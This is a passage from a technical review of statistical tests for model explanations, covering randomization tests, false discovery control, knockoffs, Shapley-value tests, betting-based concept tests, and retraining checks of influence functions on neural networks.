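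The rule comes from knockoffs, a testing method that Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) extended well beyond its original linear setting in *Panning for Gold*. They show that without the 1 in the numerator, the rule controls only a weaker quantity, in which $1/\alpha$ is added to the number of findings before the share of false ones is calculated. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) leaves out the 1 and relies on a proof for large samples.

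The 1 in the numerator also prevents the OSFT from reporting only a few findings. Even if no difference is below $-z^*$, the numerator is 1, so a ratio of 0.2 or less requires at least $1/0.2 = 5$ findings. If one difference is below $-z^*$, it requires at least ten. At a target of 5%, the minimum is 20. An image divided into four patches could never produce a finding at the 20% level, however strongly the model relied on one of them.

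Burns and colleagues therefore pool features from many inputs and apply one threshold to all of them. They pooled 222 hand-selected patches from 50 images, an average of 4.4 per image, and, separately, 95,518 words from 1,000 film reviews. Pooling solves the arithmetic problem, but the error rate then applies to the pool as a whole rather than to each input. At a 20% target error rate, every patch selected for one image could be a false finding while those selected for the other 49 were mostly right. Whether a patch is selected also depends on which other images are in the pool, because they help set the threshold. Both may be drawbacks for someone who wants to explain a single prediction.

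A two-sided OSFT needs a second redraw. The statistic becomes the squared distance from the model's output on that redraw, $\bar y$, so $T(y) = (y-\bar y)^2$. An important feature then has a large positive difference whether it raised or lowered the output.

### When the guarantees hold

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule keeps the IRT's FDR at or below the target if the tests are independent, or if they are positively dependent in a certain technical sense. Independence is plausible when the features are independent and the model adds up a separate function of each, because redrawing one feature then changes only its own term, and its p-value depends only on its own value. Correlated features or interactions between them can make the tests dependent.

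Burns and colleagues mention a more cautious alternative, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows any dependence between the tests. With five tests, it divides the target by $1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15 = 2.28$, so a 20% target becomes 8.8%. In the earlier example, the limits for the two smallest p-values fall to 0.018 and 0.035, and only the feature with p = 0.01 is still significant.

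Candès and colleagues point out that correlated p-values can make the share of false findings vary greatly from one list to the next, even when the average error rate stays on target. The procedure may usually report nothing but occasionally produce a list with far more false findings than the target suggests.

For the OSFT, Burns and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most $\alpha$ if the differences $z_i$ are independent. Pooled inputs only partly meet this condition, because separate images can be independent but patches of the same image usually are not. For independent inputs with at most $N$ tested features each, they prove a looser bound of $N\alpha$.

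That bound is often too loose to be useful. With five patches per image and $\alpha = 0.2$, it is 1, which the share of false findings can never exceed. Guaranteeing a share of at most 20% would require $\alpha = 0.04$, and the test could then report nothing until at least 25 patches passed. For 100-word reviews tested at the 15% level that Burns and colleagues used for text, the bound is 15. So the main support for using the OSFT on real images and text comes from simulations, in which both tests nearly always stayed below their target.

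### Features the model relies on but the tests leave out

A model can depend strongly on a feature that is not significant in either test. Suppose the predicted risk rises steeply with age, and the patient is of typical age. About half of the redraws raise both the age and the predicted risk, and the rest lower both, so the IRT's p-value is about 0.5. Yet changing the patient's age might alter the prediction more than changing any other feature.

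Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. If a doctor asks why a patient's risk is unusual, it makes sense to leave out age when the patient's age is ordinary. SHAP does much the same in a linear model with independent features, where a feature at its average value scores zero. But if the doctor wants to know what the model is sensitive to, or what would change the prediction, leaving out age is misleading.

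The IRT can also report a feature that hardly affects the output. In a linear model, redrawing a feature with value $x$ and weight $w$ changes its contribution from $wx$ to $w\tilde x$. The p-value depends on how often $w\tilde x$ is at least $wx$. For a positive weight, this happens exactly when $\tilde x$ is at least $x$, so the size of the weight doesn't affect the p-value. The same holds for logistic regression, because turning the weighted sum into a probability preserves the order.

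If $Q$ drew substitutes from the training records, the IRT would almost certainly list the "under ten" feature for one of the misclassified children in Koh and Liang's hospital data, since nearly every redraw would make the patient older. But it would also list any other equally rare feature of the child's record with a positive weight, even a weight of 0.000001. The IRT therefore only partly avoids the earlier objection to conditional independence, that a trivial effect would make a feature count as important. It doesn't list a trivial feature for every input, but it does when the feature's value is unusual.

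The OSFT is less prone to this problem because it measures differences in units of the model's output. A trivial feature has a difference close to zero, which rarely reaches the common threshold. Users of the IRT can guard against the problem by also checking how much the output changed in the redraws.

The choice of $Q$ affects the definition even more. If $Q$ were exactly the feature's conditional distribution given the other features, a real value would itself be a draw from $Q$, and over many inputs the real and redrawn outputs would have the same distribution. The point null would then be true for every feature, even one the model relied on completely, so every finding would count as false.

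So a useful $Q$ has to leave out whatever in the real distribution might make a feature informative. In the simulations by Burns and colleagues, each feature usually comes from a background distribution centred on 0 and sometimes from an "interesting" one centred on 4, with correlations added in some cases. Substitutes always come from the background, so there is something for the tests to detect. For images, Burns and colleagues fill a patch with plausible background.

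The text experiment is harder to justify by this reasoning. The substitutes come from a version of BERT trained to predict masked words from the rest of the review. If the model matched the real distribution of words perfectly, the test would have nothing to detect. The findings must therefore depend partly on how the model's substitutes differ from real text, and that difference is hard to describe and was not chosen for the purpose.

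### Tests about the data

A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease needs a test of the true outcome $Y$, and conditional independence is a sensible null hypothesis for that test. It concerns the whole population and does not involve any model. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) also contrast such tests with their own, which redraw features to study how a fixed model responds to a single input.

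Testing each feature separately against the outcome is simpler but can miss important features and report irrelevant ones. Candès and colleagues give the example of two fair coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of them is heads. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. A feature with no effect can also look important because it is correlated with one that has an effect.

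Textbook p-values from a regression account for all the features together, but they can be badly wrong when there are many features relative to the number of observations. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 features. The p-value for an irrelevant feature should be below 0.05 in 5% of cases, but it was in 17% to 19%.

Their conditional randomization test avoids that problem by redrawing the feature. A researcher chooses any measure of importance, such as the size of a lasso coefficient, and computes it on the real data. The researcher then replaces the feature's whole column with values drawn from its distribution given the other features, without using the outcome, and recomputes the measure. After $K$ repetitions, the researcher computes the p-value with the same formula as in the IRT.

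If the feature adds nothing, the real column is indistinguishable from the artificial ones, so the p-value is valid however the features relate to the outcome. But the lasso has to be refitted after every redraw, which takes about 80,000 fits for the 127 hospital features with 634 redraws each.

Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) remove most of this cost in *The Holdout Randomization Test*. They split the data, fit one predictive model to the larger part, and measure its loss $t$ on the part they held out. They then redraw the feature's column in the held-out data $K$ times and measure the loss $\tilde t^{(k)}$ of the same fitted model each time:

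$$\hat p=\frac{1}{K+1}\left(1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\tilde t^{(k)}\le t\bigr]\right)$$

If a feature carries real information, the model's loss on the original data is lower than nearly all of the losses computed with randomized values of that feature, which gives a small p-value. The test needs only the model's predictions, so it works with any model. With a poor model, the test misses real effects, but its false positive rate does not rise.

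This holdout test closely resembles the IRT, but the two can correctly give different results for the same feature. Tansey and colleagues note that a poor model may base its predictions on a feature that is irrelevant to the outcome, as the hospital model probably did with "under ten". An explanation of the model should list that feature, but a test of the data should not, because redrawing the feature's values does not systematically make predictions worse.

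Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, replace a feature's values with those of other patients throughout a test set and check whether a trained model's average loss, measured against the true outcomes, rises. A feature that changes the model's output without improving its predictions does not count as important. For data recorded over time, they test whether a feature matters at all, then whether it matters within a particular time window, and then whether the order of values in that window matters. They run each later test only if the one before it is significant, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to each group of tests.

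### Knockoffs

Knockoffs can test all the features after a single model fit and without p-values. The researcher makes an artificial copy of every feature without looking at the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. A copy of "weight" therefore has the same correlation with "height" as weight itself does. If weight predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with height, its copy should look just as useful.

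The researcher fits a model, for example a lasso, to the features and copies together. Let $b_j$ be the coefficient of feature $j$ and $\tilde b_j$ that of its copy. The statistic is

$$W_j = |b_j|-|\tilde b_j|$$

For features that add nothing to the others, the signs of $W_j$ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The researcher then selects features using the OSFT's borrowed threshold rule, with $W_j$ in place of $z_i$.

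Candès and colleagues prove that this keeps the FDR at or below the target for any sample size, any number of features and any relation between the features and the outcome. Correlations between the features weaken the OSFT's guarantee but not this one, because the OSFT draws each substitute separately, whereas knockoffs are made so that they are correlated with one another in the right way. In one exact construction, the copy of the first feature depends on all the other features, the copy of the second depends on all the other features and the first copy, and so on.

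In 2018, two years before Burns and colleagues published the OSFT, Tansey and colleagues combined the knockoff rule with one redraw per feature. They used this combination in a test about data, to compare its power with that of the holdout test. They warned that it was not guaranteed to control the FDR, because separate redraws make the signs depend on one another.

All the tests based on conditional independence also work poorly when features are redundant. Candès and colleagues give an example with three features, where the third equals the first minus the second. Any one of the three can be calculated from the other two, so each adds nothing once the others are known, and all three count as irrelevant even when the outcome depends on them. Near-copies cause similar trouble in practice. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*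 (Salem, 2026) reports a simulation in which the outcome depended on one feature and a second feature was almost identical to it. The test did not detect the relevant feature in any of five runs.

### Why these tests need the feature distribution

Knockoffs, the conditional randomization test and the holdout test all require the researcher to know, or estimate well, how the features are distributed. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that some such knowledge is necessary when the other features are continuous. Suppose a test of conditional independence gives a false positive at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the null hypothesis is true. Then its chance of detecting any given real effect is also at most 5%, no better than rejecting at random, however large the sample.

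The proof encodes the feature being tested in the far digits of another feature. Let $X$ be the tested feature, $Z$ the other feature and $Y$ the outcome, and suppose that $X$ helps predict $Y$. If an observation has $X = 0.83$ and $Z = 4.27$, the proof changes $Z$ to 4.2700000083. This barely changes $Z$, but $X$ can now be recovered from its last digits. If every observation is altered this way, $X$ adds nothing once $Z$ is known, so the null hypothesis is true.

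Shah and Peters use binary digits, add a little noise to keep the distribution continuous, and show that the altered data can be made as close to the original as desired. A test that often rejects the null hypothesis for the original data must then also often reject it for the altered data, even though the null hypothesis is true there. A test that keeps false positives at 5% in every such case therefore can't reliably detect real effects.

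The difficulty disappears if $Z$ takes only a few values. If $Z$ is either 1 or 2, for example, a researcher can test whether $X$ and $Y$ are related within each group and combine the results. It also disappears if the distribution of $X$ given $Z$ is known, because a researcher can then generate valid substitutes for $X$. In other cases, testing can still work, but the theorem means that researchers have to assume their data doesn't have one variable encoded in another's tenth decimal place, which is unlikely in real datasets anyway.

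Candès and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable in parts of genetics, where researchers may control how the features vary in an experiment, or have large amounts of genetic data from people whose disease status is unknown. Shah and Peters propose instead predicting $X$ and $Y$ separately from $Z$ and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. Under some technical conditions, this test is valid for large samples if the product of the two mean squared errors from estimating the predictable parts of $X$ and $Y$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. One prediction can therefore be less accurate if the other is more accurate. But the test can miss effects that leave the errors uncorrelated on average.

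Using the wrong distribution can produce many false findings. Tansey and colleagues simulated 500 correlated features, of which 40 affected the outcome, and set a target false discovery rate of 10%. When they shuffled each column as if the features were independent, nearly 80% of the findings were false. Estimating each feature's distribution given the others lowered the rate substantially, but it still exceeded the target. Weighting the redraws pessimistically to allow for errors in that estimate brought the rate close to 10%.

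Salem used TabPFN, a model pretrained on artificial tables, to generate the substitutes. In a simulation with two highly correlated features, the false-positive rate was 10% instead of the intended 5%, which Salem attributes to imperfect substitutes. However, the simulation had only four irrelevant features and five runs, so the 10% rate represents 2 false positives in 20 tests. If the tests were independent, a procedure with a true false-positive rate of 5% would produce two or more about a quarter of the time.

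The theorem does not apply to the IRT in the same way, because the IRT's null hypothesis refers to a replacement distribution $Q$ that the user chooses. The user can draw from $Q$ exactly and has no unknown true distribution to estimate. If $Q$ produces unrealistic inputs, the p-values are still valid under the point null, but they describe how the model reacts to those inputs.

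## What Shapley values say as statistical tests

Suppose a model outputs 1 if an input has feature A, feature B or both, and 0 if it has neither. The input being explained has both. If removing a feature means making it absent, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5, because whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) redraws one feature and holds the rest fixed. The output stays at 1 in every redraw because the other feature is still present, so both p-values are 1 and the test reports neither feature.

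The better method depends on what the user wants to know. The test correctly shows that the prediction would not have changed without A. But as an explanation of what produced the output of 1, an empty list is misleading, and an even split of the credit is better.

The even split, however, doesn't show whether a model needs both features or only one of them. The earlier model that outputs 1 only when both features are present also gives each a Shapley value of 0.5, although removing either one drops the output to 0. Unlike Shapley values, the IRT can distinguish these two models. A user who suspects that A and B are interchangeable can test them as one group, but an input with many features has too many possible groups to test them all.

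### One test for every set of known features

A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over many sets of other features, while the IRT considers only the set that contains all of them. The SHAP-XRT procedure of Teneggi and colleagues has a separate test for each set. Let $C$ be a set of features that does not include feature $j$. Let $\tilde X_C$ be a copy of the input that keeps the real values of the features in $C$ and draws the rest from their distribution given those values. The null hypothesis is

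$$H_0:\quad f(\tilde X_{C\cup\{j\}})\;\overset{d}{=}\;f(\tilde X_C)$$

where the symbol means "has the same distribution as". For example, $j$ could be a patient's age and $C$ could be blood pressure and weight. Under the null hypothesis, fixing the age at its real value as well makes no difference to the distribution of predicted risks.

The simplest version of the test has three steps.

1. Keep the real values of feature $j$ and the features in $C$, draw the others, and run the model to get an output $t$.
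2. Keep only the features in $C$, draw all the others, including $j$, and run the model. Do this $K$ times.
3. Compute the p-value from $t$ and these $K$ outputs with the same formula as in the IRT.

If $C$ contains every feature except $j$, the first step has nothing to draw, and the procedure becomes the IRT for a single feature. In the either-feature model, A is tested twice. When B is known, A contributes 0 and the p-value is 1. When nothing is known, A raises the output from 0 to 1, no redraw matches, and the p-value is $1/(K+1)$, the smallest possible. A's Shapley value of 0.5 is the average of these two contributions, 0 and 1.

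### From contributions to p-values

Teneggi and colleagues prove bounds that connect the two quantities when the model's output lies between 0 and 1, as a predicted probability does. Let $\gamma$ be feature $j$'s average contribution to the set $C$, which is one of the terms in the Shapley formula, and let $p$ be the expected p-value of the matching test. Then

$$p\;\le\;1-\frac{K}{K+1}\,\gamma$$

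and, if $\gamma$ is negative,

$$p\;\ge\;\frac{1+K\gamma^2}{K+1}$$

The expected p-value depends on how often the difference between an output with feature $j$ known and one without it is zero or negative. The upper bound follows because no difference can exceed 1. If the average difference is 0.9, at most 10% of the differences can be zero or negative, so with many redraws the expected p-value is at most about 0.1.

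At a threshold of 0.05, a contribution above 0.95 therefore guarantees an expected p-value below the threshold, given enough redraws, and a contribution below −0.22 guarantees one above it. For contributions in between, the expected p-value could be on either side of the threshold. With many features, most contributions probably fall in that range.

A tiny contribution can have the smallest possible p-value. If every copy with the feature's real value has an output of 0.51 and every copy without it has an output of 0.50, the contribution is only 0.01, but no redraw produces an output as high as 0.51. If a user averages over many draws before comparing outputs, the p-value also approaches this minimum, $1/(K+1)$, for any positive contribution as the number of draws in each average grows.

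### What a large Shapley value allows one to claim

To get from single contributions to the Shapley value itself, Teneggi and colleagues combine all the tests for one feature. The combined null hypothesis is that the feature makes no difference whichever other features are known. For its p-value, they average the separate p-values with the Shapley weights and double the result, because an average of p-values is not always a valid p-value. If $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value, the expected combined p-value satisfies

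$$p_j\;\le\;2\left(1-\frac{K}{K+1}\,\phi_j\right)$$

Even with many redraws, a Shapley value has to reach 0.975 before this bound falls to 0.05. At 0.5 or below, the bound is at least 1 and gives no information. Teneggi and colleagues motivate their work with a patient whose Shapley values are 0.35 for weight, 0.30 for age, 0.20 for height and 0.15 for blood pressure, and ask which of these to report to a clinician. The bound is 1.3 for weight and higher for the others, so it doesn't justify reporting any of the four.

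A Shapley value near 1 supports the claim that the feature raises the output for at least one set of known features. Claiming that it does so for every set requires much stronger evidence. With four features, the relevant bound is uninformative unless the Shapley value is within 1/12 of 1. With ten features, the value has to be within 1/1,260 of 1, and with the 127 hospital features, within about $10^{-39}$.

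If a feature's Shapley value is close enough to −1, none of the tests can be expected to reject, even though the feature is relevant. This is because the tests detect only increases in the output. Running them on $1-f$ would detect the decrease.

A moderate Shapley value is also not evidence that a feature is unimportant. Teneggi and colleagues show this with a network trained to detect trophozoites, an infectious type of cell, in photographs of blood smears. They divided each image into quadrants, which gives eight tests per quadrant. In an image with one infected quadrant, that quadrant had a Shapley value of about 1 and all eight p-values were close to zero.

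Another image had two infected quadrants, each with a Shapley value of about 0.5, so it is a real-data version of the either-feature example. For one of these quadrants, half of the tests rejected the null hypothesis, those with the other infected quadrant hidden. The combined test still does not reject, because half of the weight is on p-values near 0 and half on p-values near 1, so the average is about 0.5 and doubling it gives 1. The averaging causes this, as a Bonferroni correction for the eight tests would reject at the 5% level with 159 redraws.

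Teneggi and colleagues leave better ways of combining the tests to future work, and they present SHAP-XRT as a way to understand Shapley values rather than as a new explanation method. Using it to explain predictions would take a lot of computation because there are so many tests. When they divided an image into 16 parts, each part had 32,768 tests.

### Testing by betting

SHAP-XRT and the IRT both fix the number of redraws in advance and end with a p-value. One can instead use e-values and collect evidence until there is enough. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, interpret it as the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor cannot expect to make money, and the chance of a payout of $1/\alpha$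 or more is at most $\alpha$. A large payout is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis, and a test at the 5% level rejects it when the e-value reaches 20.

Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, starts with one dollar, and bets half of their money on heads at even odds before each flip. Each head multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and each tail by 0.5, which averages to 1 for a fair coin. The chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars with a fair coin is at most 5%, so the bettor can reject fairness at the 5% level if their wealth reaches 20. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, seven heads and one tail bring it to $1.5^7\times 0.5\approx 8.5$. That is not enough to reject, but three more heads in a row would bring it to 28.8. The test remains valid if the bettor looks at the results and then keeps flipping, because the 5% limit applies however many flips they make.

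The p-value for the same eight flips is 0.035 if the plan was to flip eight times, and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. The e-value is 8.5 under either plan, but this flexibility can reduce power. Under the eight-flip plan, the p-value is below 0.05, while the e-value is well short of the 20 needed to reject at the same level.

### Tests for concepts

A radiologist may care more about whether a model used the size of a lung nodule than about which pixels mattered. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) uses betting to test whether a model's predictions depend on concepts that people can name. It relies on vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn images and text into lists of numbers in a shared space. Comparing an image's numbers with those for "stripes" gives a measure of how much of that concept the image contains, so users can choose their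 own concepts without collecting labelled examples.

Let $\hat Y$ be the model's output for a class such as "dog" and $Z_j$ the amount of concept $j$. Teneggi and Sulam define three null hypotheses:

- **Global:** $\hat Y \perp\!\!\!\perp Z_j$. Across many images, the output is unrelated to the concept.
- **Global conditional:** $\hat Y \perp\!\!\!\perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$. The concept is unrelated to the output once the amounts of all the other concepts are known. "Stick" might be related to "dog" across many images but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.
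- **Local conditional:** $\hat Y_{S\cup\{j\}}\overset{d}{=}\hat Y_S$. This is the SHAP-XRT null hypothesis for a single image, with concepts in place of input features and $S$ as the set of known concepts.

Conditional independence was a poor null hypothesis for input features because they completely determine a model's output. This objection is weaker for concepts. The classifier computes its output from hundreds of numbers, and twenty concepts do not fully determine those numbers, so the output can still vary when all twenty concepts are fixed.

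The global test takes two images at a time and swaps their concept amounts. If the output is unrelated to the concept, the swapped pairs have the same distribution as the real ones. A function learned from earlier images scores how well each pair fits the pattern so far, and the bet adds to the test's wealth when the real pairs score higher than the swapped ones. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. For the other two null hypotheses, Teneggi and Sulam replace the swap with draws from estimated conditional distributions.

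A stronger relationship usually makes the wealth grow faster, so the order in which concepts reach the threshold gives a ranking. P-values are less suited to ranking. But Teneggi and Sulam give no guarantee about rejection times, and the ranking can depend on the amount of data. In a test on images of coloured digits where the correct answer was known, 100 images were too few for the global conditional test, which ranked an irrelevant digit above a relevant one.

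Teneggi and Sulam control the false discovery rate across $m$ concepts by requiring a wealth of $m/\alpha$ for the first finding, $m/(2\alpha)$ for the second, and so on. With 20 concepts and a 5% target, the required wealth is 400, then 200, then about 133. The underlying result holds however the tests depend on one another, unlike the guarantee for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule.

Their main experiment used eight vision-language models and a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species. For each of the ten species that the models classified best, they tested its ten most frequent attributes and ten that it lacks. They compared their tests with a concept bottleneck model, a linear classifier that predicts the class from the concept amounts. The F1 score below measures how well each method's top ten concepts matched the ten attributes that were present. Rank agreement measures how similar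 the rankings from different vision-language models are, from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Method | F1 score | Rank agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global test | 0.65 ± 0.11 | 0.50 ± 0.20 |
| Global conditional test | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.46 ± 0.17 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.53 ± 0.14 | 0.36 ± 0.22 |

These F1 scores are less impressive given that picking ten of the 20 concepts at random would score 0.5 on average. The global test got between six and seven concepts right, compared with five by chance. The list of concepts counted as correct is also doubtful, because a model may well use the absence of stripes to recognise a polar bear, and the tests are designed to detect negative relationships as well as positive ones.

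The local test did much better on photographs of birds, with F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.93 depending on how many other concepts were known. Teneggi and Sulam took the concepts in each bird image from human annotations and scored the test against those same annotations. The scores therefore leave out any errors a model would make in recognising the concepts.

### Testing the importance of genes

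The either-feature problem also arises when researchers ask whether gene measurements help predict the course of a disease. They usually remove the genes from the model and see how much worse it predicts. If tumour stage carries much of the same information, the predictions get only slightly worse and the genes look unimportant.

In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on 676 patients with colorectal cancer to predict survival without relapse from gene activity, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour site. They tested it on another 169 patients using the C-index, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients whose outcomes the model puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The full model scored 0.754 and the model without genes 0.731, so by this measure the genes account for only 0.023 of the full model's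 0.254 improvement over guessing.

Shapley values can divide the C-index just as they divide a prediction, giving 0.130 to the genes and 0.091 to tumour stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues prefer an asymmetric version because genetic changes are often thought to lie close to the root cause of a disease. This version averages only over orderings in which the genes come before tumour stage, which raises the genes' share to 0.173 and lowers tumour stage's to 0.062. The shift follows from the assumed ordering, so it is not evidence that the ordering is right.

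They then test whether each feature matters across patients. Let $\Phi_h$ be the Shapley value of feature $h$ for the prediction of a random test patient, $\Phi_{-h}$ the sum of the other features' Shapley values, and $Y$ the patient's actual outcome. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\quad Y\perp\!\!\!\perp\Phi_h\mid\Phi_{-h}$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the feature's contributions to the predictions carry no information about outcomes beyond what the other contributions provide. One way to test it is to fit a regression of the outcomes on all the Shapley values, fit another without those of feature $h$, and compare the two with a likelihood-ratio test. The other is to group patients with similar values of $\Phi_{-h}$ and shuffle within the groups. The second test needs fewer assumptions but tends to give larger p-values.

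With the likelihood-ratio test, the p-value for the genes was 0.00002 for ordinary Shapley values and 0.000002 for asymmetric ones. Tumour stage was also highly significant in both versions, while age and tumour site were significant in neither. Gender had a p-value of 0.045 in the ordinary version and 0.163 in the asymmetric one, but it would not be significant in either under the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with a target false discovery rate of 5% across the five features.

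Unlike SHAP-XRT, this test uses the real outcomes, so it checks whether the model's use of a feature is informative about patients. It takes the trained model as given, so the p-values do not account for the different model that another sample of 676 patients might have produced. The Shapley values here also use substitute values that preserve correlations between features, which can credit the genes with information that the model takes from tumour stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against a causal interpretation without further assumptions.

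## Retraining experiments that check influence functions on small models

Leave-one-out retraining is the direct way to check an influence function's predictions. It takes a lot of computation, so most of the experiments use small models. They usually report a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the predicted and true changes follow a straight line, or a Spearman rank correlation, which compares only their order. Neither shows whether the predicted changes are the right size, since both correlations would be 1 even if every prediction were half the true change.

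### Close agreement in the first experiments

Koh and Liang began with their logistic regression for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They picked a misclassified test image, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model repeatedly, leaving out one of those images each time. Their plot shows that the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes, though they give no correlation. The LiSSA solver was also accurate with 10 repeats. With a single repeat, its results were noisier but still identified the most influential images.

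This model is a favourable case because it meets the formula's assumptions. Koh and Liang then tested models that violate those assumptions. For the support vector machine, they removed the 100 most influential images one at a time. With the smoothed hinge loss, the predicted changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the true changes. The correlation was still 0.91 with 100 times as much smoothing.

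The hardest test used the unconverged network that needed a damping of 0.01. The network had 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of the digits. The predicted changes still had a correlation of 0.86 with the true ones, again for the 100 most influential training images.

Two choices probably raised this correlation. Koh and Liang retrained the network for 30,000 steps from its existing weights rather than from random ones, so it was likely to stay close to the original, which is the situation the formula describes. They also removed only images with large predicted effects, which are easier to measure than small ones.

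### Failures on larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this success extends to other networks. They started with the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species, and a network so small that they could compute its Hessian exactly. They took the test flower with the highest loss and checked the influence predictions for the most influential sixth of the training flowers.

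Basu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between predicted and true changes when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added a damping of 0.001, and the correlation dropped to 0.508. Widening the network's hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The approximate solver LiSSA did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian, so the solver was not the main problem. The loss curved more steeply in deeper networks, which they suggest makes the straight-line approximation less accurate.

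They next trained a small digit network like Koh and Liang's. With weight decay, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The correlation was much lower for training images around the 30th percentile of influence than for the most influential ones. This fits the concern about testing only the top images, although smaller effects are also harder to rank when retraining is noisy.

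The experiments on larger networks used the 40 training images that most influenced the test image with the highest loss. The table shows rank correlations for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The networks are standard image classifiers, and the numbers in their names give the number of layers.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
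| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates generally got worse as the networks got deeper. Weight decay improved the estimates for every network on the digits, but on the photographs the estimates for VGG13 and ResNet18 were better without it. Each figure comes from a single test image, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

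Basu and colleagues also tested influence functions on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs and a network of 25.5 million parameters. For two test images, they removed each of the 50 most influential photographs and continued training for two more passes through the data. The correlations between estimated and measured influence were below 0.15.

Basu and colleagues then trained for two more passes without removing anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Extra training alone can therefore change the loss by more than removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is likely to. The low ImageNet correlations are thus weak evidence about the formula, because the "true" changes were mostly noise. They suggest removing groups of photographs for a more reliable comparison.

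### Doubts about the tests themselves

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found that neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the rank correlation, and attributed the earlier trend to a lack of statistical testing.

This does not show that size has no effect, since noisy data can also produce a non-significant result. The experiment also differed from the original in that Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer is essentially a logistic regression, the kind of model on which influence functions work best. Adding more fixed layers would therefore probably not make the influence estimates much worse.

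In these experiments, too, the accuracy of influence estimates fell sharply on larger networks. Of the networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation over ten repeats.

Their criticisms of the tests are more convincing. They show two cases with a rank correlation of about 0.85, one where the predicted and true changes agree well apart from their scale and another where the changes differ considerably. They also tracked the test loss during retraining. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which suggests that retraining moved the MNIST model away from the minimum where they had calculated the influence.

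Dataset size is also a problem, because removing one example from a large dataset may have an effect too small to measure. One flower has a weight of about 0.007 in Iris, while one image has a weight of about 0.00002 in MNIST. Epifano and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot show that influence functions are inaccurate. The same flaws also make it hard to show that they are accurate.

### Five sources of mismatch

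In their 2022 paper, Bae and colleagues explain the mismatch by changing one part of the retraining at a time until the result is the influence estimate. This gives five components:

1. **Warm-start gap.** Retraining from the original random weights can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights. The influence formula describes small changes around the trained weights.
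2. **Proximity gap.** Ordinary retraining lacks the penalty on moving away from the trained weights that damping adds.
3. **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training, which changes the model even if nothing is removed.
4. **Linearisation error.** The formula uses a straight-line approximation.
5. **Solver error.** LiSSA only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

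For each model, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and ran every version of the retraining. They measured each component as the average distance between the outputs of two successive versions on the training data. The rows below use different output scales, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
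| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer, English text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

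The first three components account for nearly all of the mismatch in the neural networks. Bae and colleagues call them gaps rather than errors because the formula and the retraining compute different quantities. The other two components, which are errors, are tiny except in the transformer, where they are still much smaller than the gaps.

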